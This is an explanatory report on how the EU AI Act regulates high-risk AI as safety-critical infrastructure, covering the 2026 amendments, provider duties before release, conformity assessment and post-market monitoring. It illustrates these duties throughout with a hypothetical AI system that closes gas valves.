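# Governing AI as safety-critical infrastructure: what firms must change in development and monitoring

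## What it means to treat AI as safety-critical

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Aircraft, medical devices and nuclear reactors are standard examples. Makers in those industries must show that a product is safe before anyone uses it, and monitor it afterwards. Lawmakers have begun to apply the same approach to some AI systems, most fully in the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, the Act is the first comprehensive legal framework on AI anywhere.

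Calling AI "safety-critical infrastructure" is a proposal for how to treat it, and the phrase has no legal definition as a category. People apply it to systems as different as a controller in a water network, the software in a surgical robot, and a large language model that thousands of other services depend on. The duties, the dates they take effect, and the supervising authority differ for each.

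### The product-safety model

The Act takes its regulatory procedures from EU product law, the rules behind the CE mark on toys and lifts. Legislators set fairly general requirements, and standards bodies turn them into specifications that engineers can test against. The maker then checks the product, alone or with an outside body, keeps the evidence on file and affixes the mark. Public authorities inspect products on sale, ask for the file, and can have a product withdrawn.

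This differs from licensing. An airliner or a reactor needs a public authority's permission before it operates. Many goods under EU product law need only the maker's own declaration, and much high-risk AI will reach the market the same way. The phrase "regulated like aircraft" is therefore misleading if it suggests that an inspector must approve each system under the Act.

Most AI never goes through this procedure. The Commission considers most systems to pose little or no risk, and the Act largely leaves those alone. It bans nine practices, including social scoring, sets transparency rules for some other systems, and reserves the product-safety procedure for high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, credit scoring and exam marking, or if it is part of a product covered by one of the older safety laws in Annex I.

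The provider carries most of the burden. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. So a firm that sells software for reading chest X-rays is a provider, and the hospital that buys it is a deployer. A hospital that commissions such software and runs it under its own name is both.

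A notified body is an independent examiner that a national "notifying authority" has vetted and designated. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that maintains a guide to the Act, lists two situations that require one, which are certain biometric systems and AI in products that already needed outside examination under the laws covering those products. The provider of an AI safety component for a power grid therefore does its own assessment.

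National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement against AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page, they can demand a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, monitor systems remotely, require corrections and impose penalties. They must also accept complaints from any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach.

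The EU AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also gave it sole charge of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Its authority over systems built on a company's own model has exceptions, including Annex I products and critical infrastructure. A developer that sold a grid controller built on its own language model would therefore answer to a national authority for the controller and to the AI Office for the model.

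### Networks, products and models

In its narrowest sense, "safety-critical" AI concerns physical networks. Annex III of the EU AI Act, as published by the Future of Life Institute, covers AI systems "intended to be used as safety components" in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, explains that legislators included these systems because a failure may endanger lives on a large scale and disrupt ordinary social and economic activity. They had in mind systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity.

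The AI Act's critical infrastructure category covers an AI system only if it is a safety component. The Act borrows its definition of critical infrastructure from a separate EU law, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, which deals with infrastructure that society depends on. RTR, the Austrian broadcasting and telecoms regulator, uses a Venn diagram to show how the two laws relate.

That test excludes many AI systems. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples alongside its draft guidelines. Systems in scope include an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water system, a system that adjusts traffic lights to the traffic, and one that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. Tools that forecast electricity demand, predict when a gas pipeline will need maintenance, or monitor a grid's communication networks for cyberattacks are out of scope. The pipeline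 tool is excluded because separate safety systems keep working without it.

One of the exclusions looks open to challenge. The Commission leaves out a system that forecasts grid imbalances, for example every fifteen minutes, because it sees no direct link to harm, though it accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability and then the electricity supply. Yet the July 2026 amendments provide that any AI system whose failure "would endanger health and safety" counts as a safety component, even if it is only meant to improve efficiency. A blackout can endanger health, so the exclusion depends on how direct the danger must be, and a firm that sells grid forecasting would be unwise to treat that question as settled.

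AI in regulated products is the more familiar case. Annex I lists the EU laws that cover these products, which include medical devices, and the Commission's usual example is robot-assisted surgery. The AI counts as high-risk if it is the product itself or a safety component of it, and if the law covering the product requires third-party assessment. The amendments narrowed this category too, so AI that serves only convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would put people at risk.

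Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to some products. Machinery joined this group in July 2026, when it moved to Section B of Annex I. The Commission must instead write matching AI requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Aircraft, which are often the model for treating AI as safety-critical, are also in this group. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it makes aviation rules for AI safety components.

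The third use of the phrase is for general-purpose models, which the Act defines as models that show "significant generality", can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different downstream systems. These models are like infrastructure because many services depend on a few of them, so a fault in one model can reach every service that relies on it. The nearest legal term is "systemic risk", which is specific to the most capable models and can spread along the chain of firms that build on them.

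The product-safety approach does not suit general-purpose AI models well. A conformity assessment examines a high-risk AI system in light of its intended purpose, which is the use its provider has specified, but a model that writes code, answers medical questions and drafts contracts has no single purpose to examine. The legislators therefore wrote separate duties for model developers that require no conformity assessment or notified body. Both sets of rules apply when a device maker or grid supplier builds a high-risk system on another company's model. The two companies will then need a written agreement on the information and technical access the system's provider needs to comply.

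### The timetable and why it slipped

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the amending regulation on 8 July 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to begin. The dates below come from that regulation and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | What starts |
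|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First eight bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models; deadline for member states to name their authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | General application of the Act; enforcement of the bans, the transparency rules and the rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
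| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including infrastructure (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in Annex I products (originally 2 August 2027) |

Somewhat oddly, enforcement has begun for general-purpose models, which fit the product-safety approach worst, while enforcement for the grid controllers and medical devices that legislators designed it for is still one to two years away. Since August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, the journalist Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The unit that carries out the evaluations had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The July amendments entitle the AI Office to "adequate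 resources", but subject to the EU's ordinary budget procedure, so they guarantee no particular sum.

Legislators said the delay was needed mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities were late. The European Parliamentary Research Service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) reports that in May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to produce standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management systems, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by then. Instead, it points developers to a voluntary code of practice, which does not give the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard gives.

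Many member states also missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming national authorities. In March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 states (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), and the Commission marked three of those as awaiting final adoption. By mid-June the Future of Life Institute counted nine states that had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, twelve that had made partial progress, and six that had designated neither.

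*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) gives a September count that looks more encouraging, with 41 market surveillance authorities across the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. But the count includes bodies missing from the Commission's lists, and it assigns supervisors to Austria, Belgium and Estonia, none of which had appointed one in June. Either those governments appointed supervisors over the summer or the count includes bodies still awaiting formal appointment. The more useful finding for firms is that two thirds of the jurisdictions divide the work among existing regulators, so a bank and a device maker in the same country may well deal with different ones.

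Notified bodies are a further bottleneck, and the extra time may not resolve it. Team-NB, the association of medical-device notified bodies, warned after the political deal of May 2026 that designation under the AI Act might not start until early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess the devices. Team-NB's members have an interest in lighter designation rules, but the short timeline is hard to dispute. The final text partly addresses their concern by allowing bodies already approved under sector laws to assess high-risk AI for eighteen months, on certain conditions. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

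A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the Commission had proposed to tie the start of the high-risk duties to the readiness of standards and other support, but legislators set fixed dates instead. Firms can now plan around those dates, but they bear the risk that the standards won't be ready by then.

A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date may keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For other systems, the rule gives providers a reason to launch early and then avoid changing the design, which is an awkward incentive for software that may need safety improvements.

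### Where evidence can come from

Nobody can yet measure how the Act's high-risk duties affect safety, because none of them applies before December 2027. Evidence on what firms should change therefore has to come from other sources, all of which are incomplete.

Legal texts and standards establish what a firm must do, but not whether doing it prevents harm. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power have decades of experience with comparable duties, though an aircraft type changes far more slowly than a language model and has a much narrower job. Theory can set limits on what testing before release could prove, but it can't show how close a particular product comes to those limits.

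Surveys and trials inside firms are closer to daily practice, though surveys depend on what people choose to report. In monitoring experiments, researchers can plant a known fault and see whether a method catches it, but they choose the conditions. Records of products in use cover real patients and roads but omit anything that went unnoticed or unreported. Case reports can trace one failure in detail but don't show how common it is.

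A rule that firms must monitor for drift, for example, needs several kinds of evidence. An experiment can show that the monitor detects drift. Showing that drift happens often enough to matter requires field records, and showing that anyone acts on the alarm requires a study inside firms.

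## What law and standards require before release

Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research and development done before a system goes on the market or into service, apart from testing in real-world conditions, so the duties take effect at release. But a provider can meet them only with evidence that its engineers produced much earlier, such as the reasons for a design choice, the origin of the data, or the pass mark they set before running a test. A team that starts collecting this evidence a month before launch will probably be unable to reconstruct much of it.

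*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the duties as they have stood since July. The duties roughly follow the order of a development pipeline, and a hypothetical product makes them easier to understand.

Suppose a software firm sells an AI system to companies that distribute gas. The system reads pressure sensors at the stations where high-pressure mains feed local pipes. If it predicts that the pressure is about to exceed the safe limit, it sends a command to close a valve. It acts within seconds, without waiting for a person. The firm built the system on a model that it licenses from another company, pretrained to forecast sequences of measurements. Each station also has an older mechanical shut-off valve that works without software.

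### Purpose and classification

Machine-learning teams usually start from a product brief and a target metric, but the EU AI Act also requires the provider to define the system's "intended purpose", meaning its specific use, context and conditions of use. Under Article 3, the instructions, technical documentation and sales material together determine that purpose, so a claim in a brochure can widen it. Article 8 ties the later requirements to the intended purpose.

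Annex III covers AI intended as a safety component in the supply of gas. Since July, a component has counted as a safety component if its provider intends it to protect property or people's health and safety, or if its failure would endanger them. According to recital 7 of the amending regulation, the old definition risked classifying too many systems as high-risk.

The gas system is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent dangerous pressure. The mechanical valves affect only whether a failure of the AI would endanger anyone, not whether the system is a safety component.

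The firm should not be able to use the exclusion for performance optimisation by renaming the product a "pressure optimiser" that reduces leakage while leaving the valve command in place. The exclusion does not cover systems whose failure would endanger people, and a faulty optimiser could shut off a district's heating on a freezing night. The mechanical valve would not prevent that, because it protects only against too much pressure. A version that only sounds an alarm in the control room would probably count too, since its purpose is still to prevent harm.

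Article 6(3) also exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its reasoning before release and register the system. Software that closes gas valves by itself is unlikely to qualify. The Commission was due to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but in June the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) still described them as a draft.

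The firm should also check whether EU product law applies, especially the rules on pressure equipment. If a system falls under both Annex III and a product law in Section A of Annex I, Article 43 requires the provider to follow the product law's assessment procedure, which may involve a notified body. We assume here that no such law applies to the gas software. The record from this stage is a dated statement of purpose, with the reasons for the classification.

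### Risk management and testing

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to manage risk for as long as a system is in use, starting from the harm it could do to people. Machine-learning teams normally start from their model's errors and fix the worst ones. Under Article 9, the provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must estimate those risks for the intended use and for foreseeable misuse, add any that monitoring later reveals, and adopt measures against them.

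The provider must take those measures in order. It must first remove or reduce a risk through design, as far as technically feasible, so it cannot rely on a warning in the manual instead of making a feasible design fix. It must then add controls for whatever design cannot eliminate, and finally provide information and training for the deployer.

For the gas system, the obvious hazard is a missed pressure rise. A wrongly closed valve is also dangerous because it cuts off heating, and when the supply returns, gas can escape from an old appliance whose flame has gone out. A more sensitive alarm catches more real events but also causes more false closures, so the firm has to decide how much of one hazard to accept to reduce the other. Foreseeable misuse might include a control room that keeps the system running with broken sensors, or a customer that installs it on pipes at a pressure outside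 the range of the training data.

Article 9 requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", but sets no numerical limit. The provider makes the initial judgment. Testing must use metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. As an illustration, the gas firm might commit to detecting 99.5% of dangerous pressure rises within five seconds, with at most one false closure a year per hundred stations. Whether any feasible test could confirm these figures is a separate statistical problem.

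Engineers often choose an alarm threshold after looking at validation results, and they may continue to do so, but they must set the pass mark for release before the release test. Firms prove this with a risk file and a set of test reports, which Annex IV requires the responsible people to date and sign.

### Data

Most teams already collect, clean, label and split their data, but they often lack a written account of how they did it. Article 10 requires data governance that covers the data's origin, the preparation steps, the assumptions about what the data measure, and any gaps. The provider must also look for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights. Data sets must suit the system's purpose and represent its setting well enough, and they must be complete and error-free "to the best extent possible". The qualifier matters because no sensor archive is free of errors.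 If a system involves no training, these rules apply only to its test data.

Dangerous pressure rises are rare, so the gas firm may have years of normal readings but only a few dozen real events, and will have to simulate more. It then needs to record the simulator's assumptions about pipes, valves and demand, because a model can learn the simulator's quirks instead of the gas network's behaviour.

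Bias matters even in data about pipes. If most readings come from city stations, the system may do worse at rural stations with older sensors, putting the people who live near them at greater risk. A provider may need sensitive personal data to find such differences in systems that make decisions about individuals. The July amendments moved the permission to process such data into a new Article 4a and, as the European Union explains in recital 9, extended it to deployers and to other AI systems and models. The processing must still be strictly necessary.

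Under Article 42, authorities must presume that a system trained and tested on data from its intended setting meets the duty to take that setting into account. This gives the gas firm a reason to adapt and test its model on data from each customer's network, not only on a pooled archive. The evidence for the data stage is a datasheet for each data set, recording where the data came from and how they were selected, labelled and cleaned.

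### The technical file and the logs

Many teams keep a model card, a short public summary of a model, and use software to track their experiments. These records supply part of the required technical documentation. Annex IV lists nine headings for it. Under the harder entries, the provider must explain the reasons for its key design choices and assumptions, what the system optimises for, the trade-offs it made to meet the Act's requirements, and why its performance metrics are appropriate. The documentation must also cover computing resources, cybersecurity, human oversight and the plan for post-market monitoring.

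For the gas firm, this means recording why it chose its balance between missed events and false closures. If it plans to retrain the model every autumn, it should describe the retraining in the first assessment, with the tests each new version must pass, because changes planned there may not need a new one.

Article 11 requires the provider to prepare the file before release and make it clear enough for an authority or notified body to assess compliance from it. The provider must keep the file for ten years after release. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission must produce and notified bodies must accept.

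Firms also need to change what they log and why. Developers usually log crashes and response times to debug the service, and delete the logs when storage gets expensive. Article 12 requires a system to record events automatically over its lifetime, so that people can identify dangerous situations, spot substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. The gas system should store the sensor readings, the model's estimate, the model version, the alarm threshold in force, each command, the valve's response and any operator override. Without the version number, an investigator could not tell which model closed a valve.

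Providers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months. Six months could miss a whole winter, when demand for gas peaks, so the gas firm would do better to keep them for several years. The gas distributor must keep any logs on its own servers, also for at least six months. The evidence of compliance is a log specification in the file and a test showing that an engineer can replay an event from the stored records.

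### Instructions and human oversight

Article 13 requires instructions that the deployer can understand and use, whereas software documentation is usually written for other developers. The instructions must cover, among other things, the intended purpose, the tested level of accuracy, the circumstances that could lower it, foreseeable risks, oversight measures, maintenance, and any changes the provider has planned. The gas firm would have to state the pressure range it tested and describe what happens to detection when a station loses one or two sensors.

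Article 14 requires providers to design systems that people can oversee effectively. The staff in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The provider can build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. These measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

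Nobody can review a valve closure in five seconds, so the gas system needs oversight other than a dashboard with an approve button. The firm could limit how many valves the software may close without confirmation, show operators which readings triggered a closure, and give them an override that they practise using.

Article 14 requires the stop function to halt the system "in a safe state", which is hard to define here because halting with the valve open removes the AI's protection, while halting with it closed cuts off customers. The firm might define the safe state as one where the software is off, the valve stays in its last position and the mechanical shut-off is active. It would then have to test that the stop command produces this state, including while a valve is moving.

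Annex IV requires an assessment of the oversight measures. The Act does not prescribe trials with real control-room staff, but it is hard to see how else a provider could show that operators can do what the design requires of them.

### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Teams typically report a model's score on test data held back from training. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. It doesn't define that level, but leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. The provider chooses the metrics and declares the results in the instructions for use, so customers and authorities can hold the provider to those results.

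Robustness means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those from people or other systems. The gas firm would need to test the system with disconnected sensors, delayed messages and readings stuck at one value. The Act mentions technical redundancy as one solution, and the mechanical valve is an example.

Article 15's cybersecurity requirements cover attacks specific to AI, which an ordinary penetration test might miss. These include tampering with training data or pretrained components, and inputs designed to make the model err. An attacker who could falsify a few sensor readings might make the gas system close valves across a city, and the mechanical backup would again not help. The firm should therefore stage that attack itself and keep the results with its other test reports. A system that also falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and meets the relevant conditions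 there counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

### Models bought from other firms

The gas firm is responsible for the whole system, even though it did not train the underlying model. Article 25 requires the firm to have a written agreement with the model's supplier and with any other third party whose tool, service, component or process goes into the system. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the firm, as the system's provider, needs to comply fully. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements.

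The gas firm should ask for a description of the training data, a list of known failures, and the right to run its own tests. It also needs control over which version of the model it uses, because if the supplier hosts the model and updates it without notice, the test reports on file will no longer describe the model in use.

Suppliers of free and open-source components do not have to sign such agreements, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A firm that downloads a general-purpose model under an open licence may have nobody to negotiate with, but it still has to complete its file.

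Companies can also become providers without meaning to. Article 25 treats anyone as a provider if they put their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modify one, or change another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A gas distributor that bought a general fault detector for its pumps and connected it to safety valves would take on all the provider's duties.

The original maker then stops being the provider of that specific system but must help the new provider. Under the July amendments, this help includes, where relevant, documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information on known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for purposes such as testing. The maker has no duty to help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. Many vendors will probably include this exclusion in their standard terms, and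 buyers should check for it before they start building.

### The quality management system and EN 18286

Article 17 applies to the provider's organisation. Even if its software team already has code review, automated tests and a release checklist, the provider needs written policies and procedures on thirteen subjects, including design control, testing, data management, changes, incident reporting, contact with authorities and security of supply. It must also set out the responsibilities of managers and staff. At the gas firm, a named person should have authority to stop a release, and the records should show that this person saw the test results.

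The law allows smaller firms to run simpler quality systems, but they must provide the same level of protection. Companies that already run a quality system under sector law may add the AI elements to it.

EN 18286, the Act's first harmonised standard, covers this duty. According to the policy database Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect under the Act on 14 October, when the Official Journal published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says the standard applies to any sector. BSI's catalogue page for the British edition, *BS EN 18286:2026*, says it is mainly for organisations that release high-risk systems.

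The October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), begins with identifying the applicable legal requirements and writing a compliance strategy, then covers management responsibility, planning, staff and resources. A long chapter on "product realization" covers risk, design, verification, data and documentation. Another covers operation, including suppliers, changes, post-market monitoring and serious incidents. The last covers reviewing and improving the quality system. The draft was open to change, so firms should take clause numbers from the published edition.

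The standard's Annex ZA shows how it relates to the requirements of the Act that it aims to cover, and a firm gets no presumption of compliance beyond that coverage. Article 40 of the Act grants high-risk systems a presumption for the requirements in Section 2 of the relevant chapter (Articles 8 to 15), but Article 17 is in Section 3. The European Commission's request to the standards bodies likewise describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15.

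The amended Article 40 calls for standards that support a presumption of conformity for both sections, so legislators evidently wanted quality management to benefit. CEN-CENELEC also presents the standard as a clearer route to showing compliance with Article 17. A cautious provider would still treat it only as strong evidence on Article 17, because a well-run quality system does not show that the gas model detects pressure rises.

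Many firms already hold certificates for ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, or ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. ISO 9001 suits any business and centres on meeting customers' requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 is closer in subject, but it also covers organisations that only use AI, and it lets organisations set many of their own objectives. The EN 18286 draft treats quality as compliance with all the Act's requirements on providers, and adds guidance on consulting people whose fundamental rights are at stake. Neither ISO certificate gives a presumption of conformity with the Act, but a firm that holds one has already done some of the work, and annexes in the draft match its clauses to those of each ISO standard.

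The related standards, which are meant to turn Articles 9 to 15 into testable specifications, are unfinished. CEN-CENELEC lists risk management, cybersecurity and logging among the areas still to come. Article 40 requires the Commission to request standards for every requirement in Section 2, so data, human oversight and accuracy need them too. If the standards take too long, the Commission can write "common specifications" with the same legal effect under Article 41. Meanwhile, the gas firm must choose its own methods and describe them in its file.

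The drafting of EU standards for AI has also drawn criticism. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the European Ombudsman asks the Commission to be more open about the process. Openness matters because the standards will largely determine what words such as "appropriate" mean in practice.

### Self-assessment and notified bodies

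Once the file is complete, the provider carries out the conformity assessment. Under internal control, the Annex VI procedure that involves no outside body, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines the technical documentation against Section 2, and verifies that its development process and monitoring match the documentation. Annex VI does not require the person who does this to be independent of the people who built the system, but the gas firm would be wise to choose someone who is.

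Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It may have full access to the training, validation and test data where relevant, and may demand more evidence or further tests. If it finds the provider's tests unsatisfactory, it runs its own. It gets access to the trained model and its parameters only after other reasonable means have proved insufficient, so much of the examination will concern documents and data. If the training data fail to meet the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. Certificates last up to four years for Annex III systems and up to five for Annex I products.

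| High-risk system | Procedure | Outside body |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, justice (Annex III, points 2 to 8) | Annex VI | None |
| Biometrics (Annex III, point 1), with harmonised standards or common specifications applied in full | Annex VI or Annex VII | Provider's choice |
| Other biometrics | Annex VII | Notified body, or the market surveillance authority for police, migration, asylum and EU bodies |
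| Products under Section A of Annex I | The product law's own procedure, extended to the AI requirements and the quality management system | Usually a notified body; some product laws allow self-assessment if harmonised standards or common specifications cover every AI requirement |

Until harmonised standards or common specifications cover the requirements, a biometrics provider has to use a notified body, but an infrastructure provider assesses itself whether or not any standard exists.

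Biometrics firms may have trouble finding an assessor. BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog* reports that DEKRA, a German testing company, was the first body to gain accreditation for auditing high-risk biometric AI. Accreditation shows that a body is technically competent, but a national authority must separately designate it before it can act as a notified body. Firms can look up designated bodies in the Commission's public NANDO database.

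Most Annex III systems are released without an outside examination. The company that profits from a launch also chooses the metrics, sets the pass mark, judges the remaining risk and checks its own file. This seems especially odd for infrastructure, which is regulated because a failure could endanger lives on a large scale. A face-recognition system may need assessment by a notified body, while software that can cut off a city's gas does not.

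The Act provides some checks on self-assessment. Providers take legal responsibility for their declarations, and authorities can demand the technical documentation, data and source code. Article 43(6) also allows the Commission to extend all or part of the third-party assessment in Annex VII to the other Annex III areas. The Commission must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Sending every hiring tool and grid controller to a handful of newly designated bodies could delay safe products along with unsafe ones.

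The capacity argument is a good reason to wait, but it doesn't show that self-assessment works. The Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply, so the Commission has no record from which to judge internal control under the Act. Inspection after release may also come too late for a system whose first serious failure could be an explosion. A gas distributor can make an independent review a condition of purchase without waiting for the EU to require one.

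### Declaration, CE mark and registration

After a successful assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity. Annex V requires the declaration to identify the system, list the standards applied, name the notified body if there was one, and give the signatory's name and function. The declaration places sole responsibility on the provider, which must keep the document for ten years. For many software firms, this will be the first time a named person has signed for a model's compliance.

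The product then receives a CE mark. If the product is digital, the mark is too, and users must be able to reach it easily through the interface or a machine-readable code. If a notified body took part in the conformity assessment, its identification number appears beside the mark.

Providers must then register most Annex III systems in an EU database before release, along with those they have classified as not high-risk under Article 6(3). Critical infrastructure is an exception, so the gas firm would register its system at national level instead.

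Article 46 allows one exception to this sequence. A market surveillance authority may let a specific system into service for a limited period while its assessment continues, if there are exceptional reasons such as protecting key infrastructure. The authority must first conclude that the system meets the requirements of Section 2, so a gas distributor facing an emergency would still need most of the technical documentation.

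## What law requires after release

A conformity assessment covers the version of a system that the provider tested. After release, sensors age, customers find new uses, and the provider issues updates. The AI Act therefore requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it in use, report serious incidents, and repeat the assessment after some changes.

### Post-market monitoring

Article 72, in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, requires the provider to collect, document and analyse performance data "actively and systematically" throughout the system's lifetime. The data must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets Articles 8 to 15, the requirements it met at release. The common practice among software firms of tracking uptime and response times, and waiting for complaints to learn about other faults, would not comply.

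The data may come from deployers or other sources. The Act does not list these other sources, but the obvious ones are logs, maintenance records and accident reports. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. Monitoring should be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

The Act sets no interval for analysing the data. But it defines the purpose of monitoring as identifying any need for immediate corrective or preventive action, so the interval has to be short enough for that. An annual review would be too slow for software that closes valves within seconds.

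Monitoring results feed back into the risk management that Article 9 requires. When monitoring reveals a new hazard, or shows that a known one occurs more often than expected, the provider must estimate the risk again and decide whether it is still acceptable. If it isn't, the provider must apply measures in the same order as before release. For this to happen, a monitoring plan needs a limit for each metric and a named person who must act when the system crosses it.

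Providers must write the post-market monitoring plan before release, because it is part of the technical documentation. Under the original Act, the Commission had to adopt a binding template, with a list of required elements, by 2 February 2026. The July amendments replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, which the Commission must publish by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin.

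According to recital 41 of the amending regulation, the change lets providers tailor monitoring to their organisation. It also leaves them less certain about what a sufficient plan contains and makes plans harder for authorities to compare. A firm that intends to release a system in December 2027 can't sensibly wait for the guidance. Makers of Annex I products who already have a monitoring plan under product law may add the AI elements to that plan if it gives equivalent protection.

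### Deployers and records

A provider often cannot see what happens at a customer's site, so Article 26 gives deployers some of the duties. A deployer must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system on the basis of those instructions, and inform the provider where relevant. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also keep any input data it controls relevant and representative enough for the system's intended purpose. For a gas distributor, that includes replacing faulty pressure sensors.

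If the deployer has reason to think the system may endanger people even when staff follow the instructions, the deployer must tell the provider or seller and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. Suspending the system can also be dangerous because it removes whatever protection the system gave, so the instructions should explain how to do so safely.

Neither article gives the provider a right to a regular supply of data. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, and the deployer's duty to inform applies only "where relevant". A provider whose plan depends on customers' maintenance records needs a contract that requires customers to send them.

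The provider must keep its quality management documents and any decisions by notified bodies for ten years, along with the technical file. Infrastructure software can stay in service longer than that, so the gas firm would do better to keep its file until the last station stops using the system. Each member state decides how the file stays available if the provider goes bankrupt. Authorities may also request the logs that the provider controls.

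### A monitoring plan for the gas system

The gas firm's main difficulty is finding out when its model was wrong. Missed events are relatively easy to find, because if a mechanical valve shuts at a station where the software sent no command, the software probably missed a pressure rise. False closures are harder to find, because once the software closes a valve, the pressure rise it predicted can no longer occur, and the firm can't tell from the logs whether the prediction was right. The firm would have to feed the sensor readings into a physical simulation of the network to estimate what the pressure would have done.

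An outline of the plan might look like this. The intervals and limits are illustrative.

| Data | Source | Review | What prompts action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical valve trips without a software command | Gas distributors | Same day | Any trip: investigate, and check similar stations |
| Every closure, with readings, model version and overrides | System logs | Simulation within two working days; totals monthly | More than one false closure a year per hundred stations, the limit the firm set before release |
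| Missing sensors and readings outside the tested range | System logs | Daily, by automatic check | Readings outside the range for more than an hour: the distributor suspends the software at that station |
| Planned changes to pipes, valves, sensors or supply | Gas distributors | Sixty days before the work | Any change that alters pressure: change-control review |
| Updates to the licensed model, or to other AI systems that influence pressure | Model supplier and gas distributors | Before each update | Any update: repeat the release tests |
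| Near misses, complaints and failed drills of the stop function | Control-room staff | Monthly | Any new hazard: update the risk file |

A single missed event does not prove that the model has deteriorated. Over a year with twenty dangerous pressure rises, a model that detects 99.5% of them has about a one in ten chance of missing at least one. The firm should investigate every miss, but it also needs the daily check on sensor readings, which can reveal a problem long before there are enough misses to show it. The risk team would review the whole file each spring, after the heating season and before the autumn retraining.

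### Serious incidents

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Article 73 sets the deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

| Event | Latest date for the report |
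|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" (broadly, a breach affecting people in several member states) | 2 days after awareness |
| Death | 10 days after awareness |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days after awareness |

These deadlines are outer limits. The provider must normally report as soon as it establishes that a causal link exists or is reasonably likely. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. It may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

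The deadline can run from when the deployer becomes aware, even if the provider doesn't know. Article 26 requires the deployer to inform the provider immediately, and then the seller and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, the deployer takes over the reporting duty. A gas distributor that spends a day working out whom to call could use up half of a two-day limit, so it needs a phone number that someone answers at night.

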